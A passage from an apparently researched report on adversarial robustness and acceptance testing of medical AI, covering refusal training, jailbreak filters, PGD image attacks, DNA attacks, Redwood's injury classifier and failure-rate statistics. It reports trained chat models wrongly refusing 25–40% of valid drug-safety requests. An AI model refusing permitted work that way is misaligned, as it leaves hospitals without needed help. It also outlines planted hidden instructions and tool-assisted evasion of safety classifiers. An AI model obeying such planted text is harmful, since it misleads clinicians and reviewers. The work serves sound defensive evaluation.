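| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 0% | 70% |

After the training, the models also became much more likely to reject similar requests about singers, writers and places with two names, so they had learned more than a list of drugs. Their scores barely changed on ten benchmarks, which included general knowledge tests and the three steps of the US medical licensing examination.

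The main drawback of the training appeared in a much smaller test. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 valid requests that the models should have fulfilled, including ten based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B only 12, and both refused more often than before training. Chen and colleagues say that training did not cause over-rejection, because the models still largely complied and explained their refusals. But a refusal rate of 25% or 40% would be a serious fault in a system that helps hospitals write safety notices. With only 20 requests, the estimates are imprecise, and Llama3-8B's true refusal rate on such requests could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

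These refusals suggest that the models partly learned to refuse any letter that warns people about a product. Matched pairs of requests would test this. One request would be for a letter about two names for the same drug, and the other would use the same wording for two different drugs, one of which really had a new side effect. A model that had learned the difference would refuse only the first.

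Chen and colleagues also used fixed requests and did not search for new wordings that would fool the trained models. The 100% refusal rate therefore shows that the training generalized to new names, but not that the models would still refuse a determined user or even a request phrased very differently.

*Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which each medical training example had a 25% chance of including a misleading piece of reasoning. The aim was to teach the model to notice and correct a wrong initial assumption, as a doctor should when a test contradicts the first diagnosis. The trained model's performance dropped less when testers gave it misleading reasoning. The experiment drew the misleading pieces at random from a prepared pool rather than choosing them to target the model's current weaknesses.

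#### Filters and tests without a trained model

Some medical projects train a separate filter instead of changing the model's weights. *CARES* (2025) presents over 18,000 medical prompts, including disguised harmful requests, and a classifier that recognises the disguises. When the classifier detects one, the system adds a reminder to the model's prompt. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes a filter for conversations in which students practise clinical skills. Four fine-tuned language models score each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task, and a classifier uses the scores to estimate whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The false alarms often came from informal or non-medical remarks, which are common among real students and patients.

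Other work measures vulnerability without training a defence. *CLINIC* (2025), for example, tests medical and general models on noisy and informal health questions in several languages.

Planted instructions and false evidence need their own tests, because a model that rejects illogical drug letters may still accept a forged guideline. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods for Adversarial Robust Large Language Model* (2026) describes a suitable test set for systems that suggest diagnoses and treatments. It is divided equally among ordinary cases, reworded text, planted instructions, confusingly similar drug names and fabricated evidence. Including ordinary cases lets a developer measure the gain in robustness and any loss of accuracy on those cases in the same experiment.

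### Medical questions about images

The clearest test of generative medical models against newly made attacks uses images. *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images, on about 71,000 pairs of medical images and questions. The images included X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. During training, projected gradient descent (PGD) altered the pixels to make the model fail, as in Mądry and colleagues' work.

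They first trained the model to copy correct answers despite the altered pixels. One version then also went through reinforcement learning, in which a second model rewarded good written reasoning. At this stage, the attack looked for pixel changes that would lower the reward. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight types of image:

| Version of the model | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
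|---|---:|---:|
| Original, without medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Trained on ordinary images | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Adversarially trained, answers directly | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarially trained, reasons first | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Ordinary medical training made the model much more accurate but also much more fragile than the original. One would expect this if the model had learned to use many weak clues in the pixels, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Adversarial training made the version that answers directly much more robust than even the original, and its accuracy on ordinary images was only 2.7 points lower than after ordinary medical training.

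Pramana and colleagues computed the test attacks from the gradients of the model under attack, so their results don't have the main weakness of Moradi and Samwald's study. But the test used the same kind of attack as training, and Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other attack methods, altered questions or attacks aimed at the reasoning. The results also don't cover instructions written into an image, which misled the models that Clusmann and colleagues tested.

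The paper suggests that written reasoning makes the model more robust, because the version that reasons first scored two points higher under attack. Another possible explanation is that the attack was weaker against that version. A long passage of reasoning before the answer can make the gradient a worse guide to which pixels to change, so PGD may have missed more harmful changes.

*SafeMed-R1* also proposes *randomised smoothing*, which can guarantee an answer against every small change instead of only those that an attack finds. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives that answer for at least a share p of the copies, no change smaller than the following distance can alter it:

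$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then R is about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel value by only a fifth of one brightness level out of 255, so the guarantee is narrow. Running a large model on many copies of each image also takes a lot of computation, and Pramana and colleagues say that doing this for realistic medical workloads is still an unsolved problem.

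### DNA and polymers

Some scientific language models process DNA or chemical formulas instead of sentences. In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five DNA models on 26 datasets covering tasks such as finding promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells start to read a gene. They adapted TextFooler and other methods to change letters in the DNA sequence. They also tested three defences, including adversarial training, and published GenoAdv, a set of adversarial examples for others to train on.

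The paper measures a defence by the relative recovery in accuracy, which it calls the defence success rate. It reports 34.71% for training on GenoAdv "compared to training using only TextFooler samples". The wording leaves it unclear whether 34.71% is the rate itself or the improvement over TextFooler-only training, so the figure can't be compared with the gains in other studies.

A bigger problem is that few changes to a DNA sequence are sure to preserve its function. Luo and colleagues limit the distance between the original and altered sequences and keep the original label, but even a small change can alter what a sequence does. In the gene for part of haemoglobin, changing one GAG to GTG causes sickle-cell disease, while changing it to GAA leaves the protein the same. Luo and colleagues found that attacks often changed biologically important regions, and took this as a sign that the models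 had learned meaningful features. It could also mean that some of the changes altered the correct label. Training on those examples would teach a model to ignore harmful mutations.

Chemical notation has exact rules, so it can be easier to alter without changing what it describes. A polymer is a long chain of repeating units, and chemists can write the same chain by starting at a different point in the unit or by writing the unit twice. *MIPS* (2025) uses such rewritings to test models that predict polymers' properties. Existing models performed significantly worse on the rewritten versions, even though the correct predictions were the same.

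*MIPS* solved the problem with a new model rather than adversarial training. The model represents the polymer as an endless chain, so rewriting the repeating unit does not affect it. Where an exact rule like this exists, building it into the model is better than training on examples, because it covers every rewriting and cannot introduce wrong labels. Doctors' notes and scientific papers follow no such rules. Neither *MIPS* nor *GenoArmory* provides evidence about models of proteins.

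### Comparison of the trained defences

The table brings together the studies that report comparable scores before and after training. Moradi and Samwald's row uses the training set with both kinds of edit, and Ming and colleagues' row uses masking and domain-adversarial training together:

| Study and model type | Manipulation | Result under manipulation | Change on ordinary inputs | Adaptive attack? |
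|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moradi and Samwald: four biomedical encoders | Misspellings and word replacements | Average score up from 67.7 to 81.0 | Average score up by 3.3 points | Apparently not: the study does not say that the attacks were rerun |
| Ming and colleagues: study-design encoder | Replaced topic words and random edits | F1 up from 0.573 to 0.604 | F1 up from 0.668 to 0.671 | No: the edits did not depend on the model |
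| Chen and colleagues: two chat models | Illogical requests about drugs | Refusals up from 12% to 100% and from 30% to 99% | Benchmarks almost unchanged, but 5 and 8 of 20 valid requests refused | No: fixed requests |
| Pramana and colleagues: image-and-text model that answers directly | Altered pixels | Accuracy up from 26.1% to 82.3% | Accuracy down from 95.4% to 92.8% | Yes, but only with the method used in training |

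## Deciding whether the model is reliable enough to use

Every adversarially trained model described so far still fails on some inputs. A hospital or laboratory therefore has to decide how many failures it can accept, then test the model on enough inputs to show that its failures stay below that limit.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a kind of catastrophic failure that must not happen even once while the model is in use.

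The definition assumes that people can recognise a catastrophic failure when they examine an output closely, although they can't examine every output once the system is in use. The assumption is reasonable for drug doses, which a pharmacist can check, but weaker for a summary of a paper with falsified data, since even an expert may not notice the problem.

### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which no character was injured. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each proposed sentence for injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

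The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. They then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote passages that they believed described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
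- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

People labelled the results of every round. They judged that only 46% of the first set, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the third set described an injury. If the researchers had instead labelled every attack as injurious, they would have trained the classifier to reject thousands of harmless passages.

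Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a failure. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets:

| Attack | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The final classifier also caught most of the attacks written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in them.

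The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 described an injury:

| Training | Injuries missed | Safe passages rejected | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With contractors' attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

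Despite its size, this test could not distinguish between the classifiers. Detecting a miss rate half the baseline's would take about 56,000 injurious passages, assuming that the classifiers fail independently and that a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of finding the difference.

Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence that the classifier rated more than 0.18% likely to describe an injury. Before any adversarial training, the baseline classifier with a similar threshold reduced the share of injurious outputs from about 2.4% to 0.003%, but it also rejected about a quarter of safe passages.

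Rejecting outputs hardly mattered for stories, because the system could generate up to 100 alternatives. Human judges rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. A clinical system can't replace a difficult case with an easier one, so a person must handle each case it rejects. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds may not work as well on other tasks.

#### The later reassessment

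The researchers later said that the tone of Redwood's first announcement of these results had been too positive, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved, but they did not withdraw the measurements.

The researchers had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced injurious text. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not measurably reduced their rate or eliminated the worst ones. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to write a plainly injurious passage that the classifier gave only a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

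The researchers also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Many contractors had repeated a few simple tactics, and most of their examples were borderline. The classifier changed only once while the contractors were collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so they had little reason to look for new tactics. Redwood did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because a larger classifier and more frequent retraining might have improved the results.

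### How much a test without failures proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

When the test finds k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

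$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05$$

For a large test, this bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. Some examples:

| Test result | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---:|
| 0 failures in 40 trials | 7.2% |
| 0 in 300 | 1.0% |
| 2 in 2,447 | 0.26% |
| 0 in 30,000 | 0.01% |

Several of the jailbreak studies described earlier used only 40 requests, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be 7%. In the larger test of Zephyr-7B after MixAT training, the rate was close to that.

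Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Few hospitals have that many cases with expert labels.

The bound also depends on which passages are counted. Redwood's 0.26% is an upper limit on the share of injurious passages that the classifier misses. Only about 1 ordinary passage in 40 was injurious, so the limit on misses among all passages is about 0.006%. A developer could quote either figure, so a clinical team should use the one that matches its question. For example, to learn how often a tool overlooks a dangerous drug interaction when there is one, the team needs the miss rate among cases that contain such an interaction.

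The trials also have to be independent samples of real use. Ten rewordings of each of 300 questions don't count as 3,000 independent trials, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. Labelling errors also matter when failures are rare. In Redwood's test, the first two labellers disagreed on 391 passages, while each classifier missed only two or three, so a few wrong labels could have changed the result completely.

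#### When an attacker chooses the input

These bounds do not apply to attackers, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. The failure rate in ordinary use is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

A model's average failure rate is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all inputs, where P(x) is how often input x occurs and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. An input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to this average, even if the model fails on it. But an attacker needs only one input on which the model fails, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

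Suppose a model fails only when a record contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one record per million. A test of 30,000 random records has a 97% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who discovers the phrase can make the model fail every time.

Redwood's classifiers showed the same gap. Redwood's researchers estimated that finding one of the baseline classifier's failures by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 outputs, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the rewriting tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

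Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues propose measuring how often the model fails under attack and how long it takes to find a new successful attack. A hospital can also treat each attacker, rather than each prompt, as one trial. If 20 testers each spend a day on adaptive attacks and none succeeds, the chance that another such tester would succeed in a day is below about 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, tools and time.

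### An acceptance procedure

A hospital or laboratory should set its acceptance test for a model, such as one that recommends drug doses, before seeing any results. Otherwise, it may adjust the standard to fit the model.

The hospital should define the failure precisely enough for two pharmacists to apply the definition in the same way, for example as "a dose outside the safe range for this patient" rather than "a poor answer". It should also work out how many failures a year the proposed limit would allow. With 50,000 recommendations a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means five unsafe doses a year. No practical test can show that the number will be zero, so the hospital needs other safeguards if even one unsafe dose would be unacceptable.

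**Set the threshold.** Suppose the tool estimates the probability p that its recommendation is unsafe. Accepting the recommendation without a check has an expected cost of p × C_failure, while having a pharmacist check it costs C_check. The tool should therefore act without a check only when:

$$p<\frac{C_{\text{check}}}{C_{\text{failure}}}$$

If one unsafe dose is as bad as 10,000 checks, the threshold for checking a dose is a 0.01% chance that it is unsafe. This formula works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities, and they often aren't, especially under attack. The hospital should therefore choose the threshold using one set of labelled cases and test it on a different set.

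The hospital should allow the tool to abstain. Cases above the threshold should go to a pharmacist, along with refusals and answers that the software can't read. The hospital needs to limit how often the tool abstains, because a tool that always abstains passes any test for unsafe doses. An attacker might also make the tool abstain so often that pharmacists rush their checks.

**Test the human review.** Suppose the tool recommends no unsafe doses in 3,000 trials, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%. The hospital also inserts 30 unsafe doses into pharmacists' normal work in a simulation, and the pharmacists catch them all, which puts their miss rate below 9.5%. If a pharmacist checks every recommendation, the combined rate is:

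$$0.1\%\times9.5\%\approx0.0095\%$$

The combined figure is just under 1 in 10,000, reached with about a tenth of the trials the tool would need alone. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is about 90%. The calculation assumes that pharmacists catch the tool's real errors as easily as the inserted ones. A convincing forged guideline could break this assumption by misleading both the tool and the pharmacist.

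Restricting a tool's permissions so that it cannot cause a failure is better than testing for that failure, because the restriction also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. For example, a tool that can only display recommendations cannot change a prescription, whatever instructions an attacker plants in a patient's record.

The hospital should retest after each update, because newer models can be less robust, as may have happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It should keep using its current version until the new one has passed, and run new attacks against the new version. A change to the instructions, the search system or the threshold can matter as much as a change to the model.

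Testing several models also raises the chance that an unreliable one passes by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no failures in 300 trials. If a developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The hospital should therefore retest the chosen model on new cases before relying on the result.

### The decision for the screening assistant

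The assistant that screens papers on diet and colorectal cancer can illustrate a complete decision, using invented figures. The review team has found 20,000 papers and expects about 400 to be eligible. The team considers wrongly excluding an eligible paper to be the serious failure, and wants to be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of eligible papers, or about four in this review.

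Testing on a random sample of the 20,000 papers would be inefficient, since only 1 in 50 is eligible. The team instead collects 500 eligible papers from earlier reviews of similar questions. To pass, the assistant can miss at most one of them, because two misses would raise the upper bound to about 1.3%, above the 1% limit. Even an assistant with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail this test about 70% of the time.

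The team sets a strict threshold on other papers and then runs its tests:

| Test | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 eligible papers | 1 excluded | Pass: the upper bound is 0.95% |
| The same papers with ordinary typing errors | 1 excluded | Pass |
| 2,000 ineligible papers | 600 sent to a person | Acceptable workload |
| 200 ineligible papers with hidden instructions, optimised against the assistant | 80 wrongly included | Acceptable only if a person checks every inclusion |

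The team can let the assistant exclude papers. It would exclude about 13,700 of the 20,000 and leave about 6,300 for people to read, which removes more than two-thirds of the work.

A 40% success rate for hidden instructions does little damage here. If 1% of the ineligible papers contained such instructions, people would have to read about 55 extra papers. The same success rate would rule out letting the assistant make final inclusion decisions or extract results, since an author could then put an ineligible study into the review.

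The team can remove some other risks without further testing by fixing the wording of the criteria and keeping the list of included papers from the assistant. It should also keep the earlier precautions of starting a new session for each abstract and searching a second database.

The remaining worry is that the papers in this review differ from those in the test. To check, the team reads 600 randomly chosen exclusions and finds no eligible papers. The rest could still include about 67 eligible papers, and ruling out more than four would mean reading about 6,200 exclusions, or nearly half. But the smaller check would almost certainly reveal a serious problem, such as the assistant missing 40% of eligible papers. If the check finds even one eligible paper, the team should read more exclusions before trusting the assistant.

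### The EU's legal requirement

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have protection against adversarial examples. These systems include AI that is a medical device, or part of one, if the device needs an independent safety assessment. An assistant that only screens research papers would probably not count as a medical device, so the requirement is unlikely to cover it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must declare their accuracy. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must also resist outsiders who try to change their outputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise distinguishes adversarial causes of changed outputs from non-adversarial ones. A clinician's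 typing error and a deliberately altered record therefore raise different legal questions, even if they lead to the same wrong dose.

Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples. It does not require adversarial training or set a maximum attack success rate. A manufacturer could use filters, human review or restricted permissions alongside adversarial training or instead of it. The article leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later, so a hospital still has to set its own limits.

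The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these requirements but left the text of Article 15 unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date applies to medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

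Even after August 2028, a device model already on the market will not have to meet Article 15 until the manufacturer significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital buying an AI device in 2029 should therefore ask for the results of attacks on the current version, since legal sale does not show that the manufacturer has tested the device against attacks.

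The requirement could also become narrower before it applies. Under the same regulation, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection and can replace parts of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate Commission proposal that would go further by exempting medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, unless the Commission specifically applied them.
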